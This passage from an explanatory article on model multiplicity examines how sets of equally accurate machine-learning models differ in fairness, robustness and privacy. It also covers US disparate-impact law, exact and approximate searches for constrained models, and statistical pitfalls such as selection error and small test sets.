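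Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital's care programme with partly synthetic records based on real patients. In one version, about 320 of every 1,000 patients qualified because they would have several chronic illnesses in the next year, and there were 250 places. They varied the models in four ways and kept those whose cross-entropy on validation data was within 0.01 of the best, about 0.28. Cross-entropy is a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. In every case, about 87% of the places went to patients who qualified.

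The measure of discrimination is the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average. The table gives the lowest ratio found with each approach, averaged over 250 simulations.

| What varied | Good models | Different selections | Lowest illness ratio | Agreement between two selections |
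|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a scoring system | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 | 95% |
| Training sample of a neural network | 997 | 997 | 1.12 | 97% |
| Order of the training data | 959 | 75 | 1.19 | 99% |
| Weights of a neural network | 999 | 54 | 1.18 | 99% |
| Lottery near the cutoff | 1 | 1,000 | 1.11 | 94% |
| All equally useful selections | – | – | 0.86 | 80% |

Jain and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between the good models and the last row.

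Researchers find only a sample of the good models, and they choose it by the wrong measure. They use the loss over every patient in the validation data, but the programme only needs a model that puts the right 250 at the top of the list for a new set of patients. Models with different losses can select the same people, and a model that researchers discarded for its high loss can still rank patients well.

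Their second reason is that the hospital always selects the patients with the highest scores. If the cutoff is 70%, a patient is refused whether a model puts their chance of qualifying at 60% or 65%. Many different models therefore lead to the same selection. In one case, 999 sets of network weights produced only 54 different selections.

The third reason is bias that all the models share. Among equally sick patients, the good models consistently gave Black patients lower scores than white patients. The data may describe some groups poorly, for example by missing barriers to preventive care. Every good model then rates some qualified patients as a risky use of a place. Switching models doesn't help these patients, but better data might.

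The comparison with all equally useful selections is very demanding, however, because Jain and colleagues identified those selections using the patients' later illnesses, which no hospital knows when it assigns places. The experiments by Bell and colleagues had the same limitation. A ratio of 0.86 is possible in hindsight, but models may not be able to achieve it from the available features.

Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the good models. That range should also be compared with the roughly 32% whom any single selection left out, since about 218 of the 250 places went to the 320 qualified patients. Using many models therefore gave a chance to, at best, about two-thirds of the qualified patients whom one model would exclude and, at worst, almost none of them.

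The lottery in the table uses a single model. It gives three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and fills the rest by a lottery among the next patients on the list, weighted towards higher scores. This lowered the share of places going to qualified patients by less than one percentage point. Jain and colleagues consider the lottery more promising than searching for further models, but its advantage in this table is small. When 55% of patients qualified for the same number of places, varying the features did better on the illness ratio and on agreement.

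These findings are compatible with the good results from Kansas and El Salvador. Jain and colleagues looked for the fairest selection among models that did not use race, while Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each group. If every good model gives one group scores that are too low, a lower cutoff for that group can correct much of the error that switching models would leave in place.

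### Less discriminatory alternatives in United States law

Under the US disparate-impact doctrine, a company can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The doctrine has applied to credit, housing and employment. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* describes how a case proceeds. A plaintiff first shows that a company's system gives opportunities to groups at different rates. The company can reply that the disparity is a business necessity, usually by arguing that it needs its model's accuracy. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need.

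A fairer model does not meet this test if it serves the business much worse. The case can therefore depend on the factual question of whether a model can satisfy a fairness constraint with a loss the business can accept. Coston and colleagues suggest their search as a way for auditors to find out. If the search finds a model with a smaller gap and a similar loss, the company will struggle to defend the original as necessary.

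The doctrine sets no numerical tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* cites case studies of companies' searches to argue that a loss of about two points can be acceptable. At that tolerance, a lender with the German Credit data could not defend a parity gap on accuracy grounds, if the study's estimated probabilities are right. A lender with data like Adult might barely be able to. The relevant loss may also be money rather than errors, since a missed default can cost a bank far more than refusing a good customer.

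Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. Because many equally accurate models usually exist, a company that hasn't searched can't credibly say that its model's disparity is necessary. *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, which Black also co-wrote, supports this argument by showing that a model chosen for accuracy alone is unlikely to be among the fairest. According to Jain and colleagues, courts have sometimes required defendants to make a "reasonable search".

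In the same year, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun described how lenders could run such a search and developed an algorithm that looks for the least discriminatory linear model. A complete search could help either side. If it finds nothing, the lender has evidence that no less discriminatory alternative exists among linear models with the features it used, although a tree or better features might provide one. A model that passes a fairness test on the lender's past data may also be less fair to new applicants.

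The most effective methods raise a legal problem. A lender that sets separate cutoffs for men and women will sometimes approve one applicant and reject another with the same score. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports that legal scholars disagree about how far companies may use group membership to reduce disparities. A company can instead train models without this information and check each group's results only afterwards, but doing so may leave much of the disparity.

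Federal support for the doctrine has weakened. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, in employment as well as lending. The order did not change the statutes, which a president can't repeal by order. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employers into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, including a provision on alternative practices.

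The change went further for lending. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21 (agency summary in congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The Bureau now holds that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims at all. The Bureau had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Bureau argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects (summarised in KPMG, 2026).

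Courts may not agree. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, considered this an open question when the rule came out, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them. It was the second such lawsuit, according to the Law360 headline *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

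States can also have their own rules. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids. If courts accept that argument, lenders may be unable to use separate cutoffs by race and may have to choose among models that ignore race. On the German Credit dataset, choosing the fairest of 40 random models removed less than half of the gap between men and women.

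## Searching for a model that meets several constraints at once

A lender that picks the fairest of 40 random models examines only a tiny part of the Rashomon set and checks only for fairness. It may also need a model that is short enough to read and never gives an applicant a better score for missing a payment. The lender needs a more systematic search to find a model with all these properties or learn that none exists.

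### When each constraint is feasible but the combination is not

Suppose a user choosing among the sixteen classifiers wants one that uses at most one feature and whose selection rates for the two groups differ by no more than 50 percentage points.

| Requirement | Best classifier | Errors in 100 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "b" | 34 | – |
| At most one feature | "b" | 34 | 0 |
| Selection rates within 50 points | "a and b" or "a or b" | 35 | 1 point |
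| Both | "a" | 36 | 2 points |

At a tolerance of one point, the Rashomon set contains classifiers that meet either requirement, but none that meets both. Requiring both reduces accuracy by two points, more than the sum of the two separate losses.

The accuracy lost by imposing several constraints together is at least the largest loss from imposing any one of them, because a model that meets all the constraints also meets each one. But the separate losses don't limit how large the combined loss can be. Testing the constraints in pairs doesn't show whether a good model can meet all of them either. With three constraints, there may be a good model for each pair but none that meets all three.

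The analyst therefore has to search for a model that has all the properties at once. The analyst can list every good model and test each one, or write the requirements into an optimisation problem and use a solver to look for a model that meets them.

### Listing every good tree

With ten yes/no features, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four or less, too many to check one at a time. The good ones are often few enough to store. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, which finds all the good trees without building the rest. It accepts a tree if

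error rate + λ × (number of leaves) ≤ (1 + ε) × (lowest such total for any tree)

TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the best tree, which sets the limit on the right. It then rules out partly built trees as GOSDT does, but keeps any that could still come within the limit, even if they could not beat the best tree.

In the earlier example, where each leaf added one point, GOSDT could discard a partial tree whose total was at least 31, because the best tree's total was 30. If ε is 10%, the limit is 33, so TreeFARMS can't discard the tree yet. Suppose some cases in its unfinished leaves have identical features but different labels. No tree can separate them, so every tree makes at least as many errors on them as there are cases with the rarer label. If these errors amount to 1.5% of all cases, the total rises to at least 32.5. Another split would add a leaf and raise the total to at least 33.5.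 TreeFARMS can therefore discard every tree that splits further, and only has to check this one without more splits.

The list can still be very long. On the COMPAS data, with a penalty of half a point per leaf and a tolerance of 15%, it contains about 10¹² trees. TreeFARMS saves memory by storing together subtrees that cover the same cases and have the same total, and there are many of these because errors come in whole numbers. Even so, testing 10¹² trees at a million per second would take more than 11 days. For sets this large, Xin and colleagues provide a way to draw trees at random, but a random sample can easily miss a rare tree that meets every requirement.

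When the list is short enough, users can filter its trees by any combination of properties they can check, including ones nobody thought of before the search. Users can also reuse the list if some records turn out to be wrong. Hsu and colleagues prove that if K of n records change, every model within a tolerance of θ before the change is within θ + 2K/n afterwards. With 50 corrections in 10,000 records, a list made with one extra percentage point of tolerance still contains every model within the original tolerance on the corrected data.

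Changing the loss is harder. Xin and colleagues prove that a long enough list of trees chosen for ordinary accuracy contains every tree that does well on balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight. If 70% of cases are negative and a user wants every tree with a balanced total of up to 30 points, the ordinary list would have to include trees with totals of up to 42 points. Predicting "no" for everyone is wrong in only 30% of cases, so that list would contain a huge number of poor trees.

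An analyst can also restrict the model class to meet one requirement before listing the models, as Babbar and colleagues did with falling trees, and then filter the list for the other requirements.

### Faster lists that may be incomplete

TreeFARMS often runs out of memory when there are many features. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* needs less memory and lists the trees in order, starting with the lowest total. Vidal and Ferry point out that users can stop it once they have enough good trees. The trees listed by then are still a complete Rashomon set, but for a smaller tolerance.

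Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, made the search much faster by giving up the guarantee of completeness. For each possible question, their algorithm, PRAXIS, uses a quick method to complete the tree on both sides. If the completed tree exceeds the limit, it discards the question.

This test can discard good trees. Suppose the limit is 31 points and the quick method completes the two sides with totals of 16.8 and 14.6. The sum is 31.4, so PRAXIS discards the question. A better method might have completed them with 16.2 and 14.4. The sum would then be 30.6, within the limit. TreeFARMS would keep the question because its test is based on how good a completion could possibly be, not on one particular completion.

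PRAXIS recovers some of these trees by adjusting its limits during the search. Suppose the quick totals for another question are 16 on the left and 14 on the right. PRAXIS first searches the left side for subtrees with totals up to 17, since 17 + 14 = 31. If the best one it finds has a total of 15, the limit on the right becomes 16. If it then finds a subtree on the right with a total of 13, the limit on the left rises to 18, and PRAXIS searches that side again.

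Heile and colleagues compared running times for trees of depth five or less, with a penalty of two points per leaf and a tolerance of 3%. A dash means the algorithm didn't finish within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Records | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
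| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Adult | 48,842 | 209 | – | 16 hours | 4.5 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 minutes |

On 22 datasets where the complete list was available for comparison, PRAXIS found nearly all of it. At two points per leaf, it found every tree on 20 of the datasets. At half a point per leaf, which allows larger trees, it found every tree on 14, and its lowest average was 98.4% of the trees.

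Missing 1.6% of the trees hardly matters if thousands of trees meet the user's requirements, but it could matter if only one does. PRAXIS misses trees that its quick method can't complete well, so the missing trees are not a random sample. They may include trees with unusual combinations of features, which might be needed to meet a demanding set of requirements. Heile and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

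### Optimising without a list

Langlade and colleagues avoid listing models altogether. They use an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They first find the lowest training loss in the class, L(f\*), with no limit on size. They then solve

minimise gap(f), subject to size(f) ≤ k and L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ

where gap(f) is group 1's rate of positive predictions minus group 2's. Reversing the sign and solving again gives the largest gap. The two answers are the ends of the range of disparities among all good models of that size.

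Each weight in a scoring system must be 0, ±1, ±2, ±5, ±10, ±20, ±30 or ±50. The program has a yes/no variable for each combination of a feature and a non-zero weight, and the number of "yes" values is the size of the system. Another yes/no variable, zᵢ, records whether the system misclassifies case i, so the average of the zᵢ is the loss. The program can calculate each prediction from zᵢ and the true label, then use the predictions to calculate the rate for each group.

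The new objective, the gap, requires one extra rule. A program that minimises errors only needs a rule that sets zᵢ to 1 when a prediction is wrong, because recording a false error would make its result worse. False errors can help when the objective is the gap, because the solver could record a correct prediction of default as an error, count it as "no default", and change the calculated gap without changing the model. Langlade and colleagues therefore add a rule that sets zᵢ to 0 when the prediction is right.

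Earlier methods, including the one Coston and colleagues used on COMPAS, replaced the error rate with a smoother loss that is easier to optimise. According to Langlade and colleagues, this makes the Rashomon set look smaller than it is and understates how much fairness can vary within it.

The solver divides the possible systems into groups, such as those that give late payments a weight of 5 and those that don't. In each group, it temporarily allows fractions between "yes" and "no", which makes the problem easy to solve. The solution gives a gap that no real system in the group can improve on. If the solver has already found a system elsewhere with a better gap, it discards the group. It finishes when no group could contain a better system than the best it has found.

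### What a failed search proves

An analyst can show that a set of requirements is feasible by finding one model that meets them, using any search method. Showing that the requirements are infeasible means ruling out every model in the class. A search that skips some models can't do this, because one of the skipped models might meet the requirements.

Incomplete searches can miss many good models. Heile and colleagues tested RESPLIT, an earlier approximate method, on the Churn and Electricity datasets. None of the trees it returned were in the target Rashomon set, while PRAXIS found over a million trees better than RESPLIT's best. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared a simpler way of collecting good models with TreeFARMS on three datasets. On all three, the simpler method found fewer cases on which good models disagree. An incomplete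 search will usually find fewer, because adding a model can reveal new disagreements but can't remove old ones. It can also miss the fairest models.

If no model on a complete list passes the filter, no model can meet all the constraints. The same is true if the solver for an integer program rules out every part of the problem. A solver that stops early can still prove that some gaps are impossible. Suppose the best system found so far has a gap of 8 points, and the solver has shown that no system can have a gap below 3 points. Exact parity is then impossible within the limits on size and loss, but a gap of 5 points may still be possible.

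Mathematical bounds can sometimes prove, without any search, that no model meets all the constraints, as the bound from base rates did when the outcome equalled b. On noisy data, the bounds are usually too loose to prove this. Vidal and Ferry note that exact search is still difficult on large problems, although the best solvers for integer programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

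An analyst can save time by running a fast, incomplete search first, since any suitable model it finds shows that one exists. An exact search is necessary only if the fast one fails. If the exact search also finds no suitable model, its result proves only that none exists in the class searched, for the training data and tolerance used. For example, such a proof from the scoring-system program does not rule out a system with a weight of 3, because 3 is not on the list of allowed weights.

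### Small scoring systems and group disparities

Langlade and colleagues applied their program to the Adult and COMPAS datasets and to records of credit-card default in Taiwan. They drew five random training samples of 500 cases from each. The solver reached a proven optimum in every run, though some runs needed several restarts.

Their percentages are not percentage points of accuracy. They place the limit on the loss between that of the best model and that of the majority guess, which predicts the more common label for everyone:

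limit = (1 − p) × (loss of the best model) + p × (loss of the majority guess)

Suppose, roughly as in the credit data, that the best scoring system is wrong on 15% of a sample of 500 and the majority guess is wrong on 22%. The best system then makes 75 errors and the majority guess makes 110.

| Value of p | Highest error rate allowed | Extra errors allowed in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.07% | 0 |
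| 5% | 15.35% | 1 |
| 10% | 15.7% | 3 |
| 20% | 16.4% | 7 |

With these figures, the "1% set" contains only systems that tie for the fewest errors.

The next table gives the lowest and highest gaps that Langlade and colleagues found in the credit data, averaged over the five samples. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Model and size limit | 1% set | 5% set | 10% set | 20% set |
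|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system, 15 coefficients | −16.0 to 5.9 | −18.5 to 7.7 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scoring system, 9 coefficients | none | −9.8 to −1.7 | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Decision diagram, 7 nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −28.0 to 20.0 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Decision diagram, 4 nodes | −27.2 to 18.1 | −27.3 to 19.7 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

The nine-coefficient systems show that requirements can conflict even when each can be met separately. The 10% set contains systems this small, as well as larger ones, some of which favour women and others men. But even the nine-coefficient system in that set that is most favourable to women predicts default slightly more often for women than for men, on average over the samples. Langlade and colleagues conclude that under these limits discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable".

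That conclusion is too strong. The upper end of −0.9 is an average of five numbers with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. With that much spread, at least one of the five must be positive, so in at least one sample some nine-coefficient system predicted default more often for men. The tolerance is also very strict. In the 20% set, which allows only about 1.4 points of extra error in the example above, the average range for nine coefficients includes zero.

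The conflict is more serious on COMPAS. Scoring systems in the 1% set needed at least 14 coefficients, while the 20% set included systems with only five. But these five-coefficient systems all predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for others, by at least 18.7 points on average over the samples. If the best system errs on 30% of cases and the majority guess on 45%, the 20% set allows error rates of up to 33%, so three extra points of error would not have been enough to bring a five-coefficient system close to parity.

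The conflict also depends on the definition of fairness. On Adult, every scoring system with fewer than 20 coefficients in the 20% set predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. Under equal opportunity, which compares only people who really have high incomes, systems of the same size could favour women.

Decision diagrams, which resemble trees except that separate branches can rejoin, offer much more choice. In every decision-diagram row of the table, the range extends well to both sides of zero. On COMPAS, even the 1% set contained four-node diagrams that predicted reoffending less often for Black defendants, by up to 10 points. A company that claimed business necessity because no small scoring system was fair would therefore have to explain why it couldn't use a diagram.

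One possible answer is that people can't easily read these diagrams. Each node is a weighted sum of all the features, so a single node can do everything a scoring system does. With the 21 features in the credit data, a four-node diagram can have 84 weights. The limit on the number of nodes was meant to produce a model that someone could check by hand, and a diagram with that many weights hardly does that, even though it meets the limit. Because the model is so flexible, part of its wide range may also come from fitting quirks in the 500 training cases.

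### One tree for every criterion, or a different tree for each

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2025) reports more encouraging results. The study listed all the good sparse trees for several datasets about high-stakes decisions and scored them on seven measures of trustworthiness, covering properties such as fairness, stability, robustness and privacy. For each measure, the list almost always contained a tree that did at least as well as methods designed to optimise that property.

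In their later paper, Hsu and colleagues explain that the study evaluated "each property separately per model", so the fairest tree on a list may be easy to attack. The study supports the claim that each property is available in the Rashomon set, but not that any one tree did well on all seven measures.

It also used a different standard of success from Langlade and colleagues. A tree can match the best specialised method for fairness and still have a large gap between groups, if the specialised method has one too, so both findings could be true of the same dataset.

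A longer list is more likely to contain a suitable tree when the requirements are unrelated. If a fifth of the trees meet each of seven requirements independently, about 13 trees in a million meet all seven. If two requirements conflict directly, the list may contain no suitable tree, however long it is. Researchers who already have the list can find out whether it contains one by checking the trees against all the requirements, which takes far less computing than making the list.

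### Robustness and privacy

Hsu and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind between robustness and privacy. They call a model robust if small changes to a person's features don't reverse its predictions, and private if it reveals little about the people in the training data.

Small trees are good for privacy. A tree with fewer leaves can take fewer forms, so it can reveal less about its training data. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information a tree can carry about that data grows at most roughly in proportion to its number of leaves. But small models are easy to attack. If the first rule in a rule list depends on a single yes/no feature and predicts "no", anyone who can change that feature can get a "no", whatever their other features are.

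An institution can respond to an attack by switching to another good model that relies on different features. This helps only if the two models disagree on the altered cases. If an attack raises the first model's error rate to 60%, and the replacement gives the same prediction on 90% of the altered cases, the replacement's error rate is at least 50%. In experiments with sparse trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree in the Rashomon set and found that the trees whose predictions differed most from it held up best.

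Those different trees also reveal more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues built Rashomon sets from samples of 100 cases, then used a program to try to reconstruct each sample from up to 200 trees in its set. The reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed widely than when they all resembled the best tree. Releasing more trees improved the choice of replacements after an attack but made the training data easier to recover. They found a similar pattern with small neural networks.

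Filtering the list for one good tree doesn't resolve this conflict, because it concerns a collection of models. One small tree can be private, but it has no replacement unless the institution keeps a varied collection, and each tree it publishes from that collection reveals more. The institution could delay the leak by keeping the spare trees secret until it needs them, but every switch would expose another tree.

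### Fairness with monotonicity in Catalonia

Some requirements are easier to combine. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of prison releases in Catalonia, extended the program by Langlade and colleagues to search for fairer scoring systems whose scores also move in the expected direction. The researchers coded all 43 features so that higher values mean higher risk and allowed only weights of zero or more, so every system in the search was monotone. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score.

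They also changed the fairness objective to handle more than two groups. The program tracks the highest and lowest false positive rates across the groups, and the highest and lowest false negative rates, then minimises the larger of the two differences between highest and lowest. With eight groups, this avoids comparing 28 pairs.

Before the search for fairness, the monotone scoring systems were nearly as accurate as monotone boosted trees, a more complex model. Their balanced accuracies on people released in 2019 were 70.0% and 70.7%. The search for fairer systems then allowed a balanced error rate up to one point higher on the training data. In the fairest systems it found, the largest difference between groups was about 5 points on the 2019 releases.

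It is less clear how much the fairness search contributed. The original scoring systems had false positive rates that differed by 30 points between groups on the training data, but on the 2019 releases they already had average differences of only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 points in false negatives. The results show that a model can have monotone weights, similar error rates and competitive accuracy, but not that the search was necessary to achieve this on new cases.

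The solver also never proved that it had found the best systems. The researchers ran it ten times for four hours each to find accurate systems, then for two hours at each tolerance to search for fairer ones. Their training data contained 10,135 releases, about 20 times as many cases as each sample that Langlade and colleagues used. The systems they found are still valid examples, but fairer ones may exist. The true loss of accuracy could also be larger than one point, because the researchers measured the one-point tolerance from the most accurate system they had found, and a more accurate one may exist.

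## Whether accuracy and constraint both hold on new data

The Catalan scoring systems stayed monotone on new cases, but the differences between groups changed. Before the search for fairness, the gap in false positive rates was much smaller on the 2019 releases than in training. Gaps can also grow, so a model that looks fair on the data used to select it may be unfair to the next applicants.

### Properties of a model and properties of a sample

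A tree with seven leaves still has seven leaves on new data, and a sum with non-negative weights is monotone for every possible applicant. An analyst can confirm both properties by reading the model. Statistical parity and equal opportunity also depend on who applies, so the analyst can only estimate them from a sample.

These estimates can be rough. Suppose a lender tests a model on 200 men and 100 women, and the model approves about 70% of each group. The standard error of the difference in approval rates, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

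√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

Even if the model satisfies parity exactly in the whole population, about one sample in twenty will show a gap of more than 11 points. Equal opportunity is harder to measure because it concerns only people with positive outcomes. If 10% of each group had positive outcomes, the comparison would use 20 men and 10 women, with a standard error of about 18 points.

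In a falling tree, the predicted risks stay in order on new data, but the actual risks of new patients may not, especially if two leaves had nearly the same rate in training.

### How small a loss of accuracy a test can detect

Accuracy is an estimate too. When an analyst compares two models on the same test cases, only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. If the models disagree on a share d of cases and their true accuracies differ by Δ, the standard error of the measured difference over n cases is

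√((d − Δ²) / n)

Suppose a fair model disagrees with the most accurate one on 10% of cases and is truly one point less accurate. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the measured difference in accuracy is 1 point, and a conventional significance test would detect the loss only about 17% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the detection rate rises to 89%. A report of "no significant loss of accuracy" is therefore weak evidence that accuracy was preserved unless the test set was large.

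*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives an extreme example from medical imaging. The study trained many neural networks for each of several tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 16% among networks of one design on breast ultrasound images. Yet across all the tasks, only two networks differed significantly from the rest at the 95% level. The test sets must have been small, because with 1,000 test images a 16-point gap would be at least five standard errors wide.

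To support a claim that a constraint barely reduces accuracy, an analyst needs to show that the loss is probably below some limit. The table gives the number of test cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the loss is below one percentage point. It assumes that the two models are equally accurate and that the analyst wants an 80% chance of showing this.

| Cases on which the models disagree | Standard error, 1,000 cases | Standard error, 10,000 cases | Cases needed |
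|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1,200 |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 0.3 points | 6,200 |
| 30% | 1.7 points | 0.5 points | 18,500 |

A constraint's effect on accuracy is easiest to verify when the constraint changes few predictions. Removing a dip in the predictor's output that affects three intensive-care patients can hardly change accuracy. Requiring parity may change a large share of predictions, so measuring how much accuracy is lost takes far more data.

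### Choosing a tolerance

No amount of data can show that the loss of accuracy is exactly zero. If we reverse the best model's predictions for one person in a thousand, a test set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody affected, and the two models then get identical scores. A larger test set would expose this change but could miss a smaller one. A flexible class will always contain models that the data cannot distinguish from the best, which is one reason to accept that the Rashomon effect is inevitable, as the title of *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) claims.

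*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) separates this kind of multiplicity, which shrinks as data accumulate, from kinds that more data of the same type cannot remove. For example, an unmeasured feature can leave several explanations that fit equally well however many cases there are. For the kind that shrinks, Parikh uses a standard result that the gap between training and population loss is at most on the order of √(v/n), where v measures the flexibility of the class and n is the number of cases. If v is 10, this bound is about 3 points with 10,000 cases and 0.3 points with a million, ignoring constants. The bound is larger than the standard error for two fixed models because it covers every model in the class at once, which is necessary if the analyst searches through them.

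If an analyst set the tolerance at whatever difference the data cannot detect, having less data would make more constraints feasible. A lender with 300 records could treat a five-point loss in accuracy as no loss, even though it would mean 50,000 extra errors in a million decisions.

It seems better to base the tolerance on the consequences of errors and then ask whether there are enough data to check it. If a lender can accept one extra error per hundred applicants, the tolerance is one percentage point whether it has 1,000 records or a million. With 1,000, it may be unable to tell whether a model qualifies. The lender should also fix the tolerance before searching for a model, since otherwise it can choose a tolerance that its preferred model meets.

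US law does not set a single tolerance. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some lower courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission suggested the looser "comparably effective". Taken literally, "equally effective" would require proof of exact equality, which no sample can provide.

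Courts also differ on how large a disparity must be. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* cites a review of employment cases in which six federal appeals circuits considered the practical importance of a disparity and three opposed doing so. With enough data, even a tiny disparity is statistically significant, so in those three circuits a large company could face liability for a gap that would be too small to detect in a small company's data.

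### Selection error

Searching over many models adds another source of error. Suppose a lender compares 1,000 models, all with a true gap of 10 points between groups, measures each gap with a standard error of 3 points, and chooses the model with the lowest measured gap. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 1,000 measurements falls on average 3.24 standard errors below the truth, so the chosen model appears to have a gap of 0.3 points, although its gap on new applicants will still be 10 points.

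In practice, the errors are not independent, because the lender tests all the models on the same people and most of the predictions are the same. An unusual sample then shifts all the measured gaps together, which does not help any one model win. The table shows the average gap that the chosen model would appear to have:

| Models compared | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
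|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | 6.7 points | 8.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.7 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |

Errors are most independent when the models often disagree. Variety among the models gives a lender a real choice, but it therefore also makes it more likely that one of them does well by chance.

The models in a real search differ in fairness, so some of the apparent improvement is usually real. If the true gaps and the measurement errors are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, half of the improvement is real on average. Among 100 models with an average gap of 10 points, the one with the smallest measured gap would then appear to have a gap of 6.5 points, but its true gap would be 8.2.

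The same problem affects accuracy. An analyst who searches a large Rashomon set for fair models and reports the accuracy of the best one on the same data will understate the accuracy lost to fairness. This is one reason to discount results measured only on training data.

### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen model again on people whose data were not used in the search. The new estimate still has a standard error of 3 points, but selection no longer biases it downwards. A test set gives full protection only once, because if the lender rejects the model and tests another on the same data, the test set becomes part of the search.

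Laufer and colleagues measured how much of an improvement remains under this check. They split each dataset into three parts and trained 10,000 models on the first, varying either the resample of the training data or the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They drew 100 of these models, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second part, and measured its gap on the third. They repeated the draw 2,000 times.

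| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in gap on the third part | Chosen model also had the smallest gap there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | 73% of draws |
| Adult, logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | 37% |
| Adult, random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | 30% |
| German Credit, decision tree | Training sample | −0.2 points | 1.1% |
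| German Credit, logistic regression | Training sample | −1.4 points | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest | Training sample | −0.6 points | 1.3% |
| German Credit, random forest | Random seed | +0.2 points | 0.4% |

On Adult, all four searches reduced the gap in at least 95% of the draws. The random forests also gained slightly in utility (the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate), while logistic regression lost some. On German Credit, choosing among 100 models by the second part found the one with the smallest gap barely more often than the 1% expected from a random pick. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and the initial gap was small.

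The repetitions redrew the candidate models but kept the same people in each part of the data, so they do not show how the results would vary with other samples. The German results still cast doubt on searches in small datasets. For instance, the fairness gains that *Be Intentional About Fairness!* calculated for German Credit may be hard to reproduce with new applicants.

### A test for fairer alternatives

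One split of the data can give a lucky answer, and someone who wants a particular result can try several splits and report the best. If each try had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, ten tries would produce at least one with probability 40%. Auerbach, Liang, Okumura and Tabord-Meehan address this in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. Their procedure has five steps:

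1. Split the data at random, for example into halves.
2. Use one half to find a candidate model, by any search method.
3. Use the other half to test whether the candidate is more accurate than the existing model for each of two groups and has a smaller gap between them. It must pass all three tests, so the p-value is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat the first three steps several times.
5. Conclude that a better model exists if the median p-value is below half the usual threshold, or 0.025 for a 5% test.

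The search can consider a million models without causing selection error, because only one candidate from each split is evaluated on the test half. An analyst can also require the new model to be monotone or to select a fixed number of people. Using the median p-value across splits makes cheating difficult, since one lucky split can't determine the result. Auerbach and colleagues prove that if the p-values are independent, seven splits are enough to make the procedure harder to manipulate than a single split.

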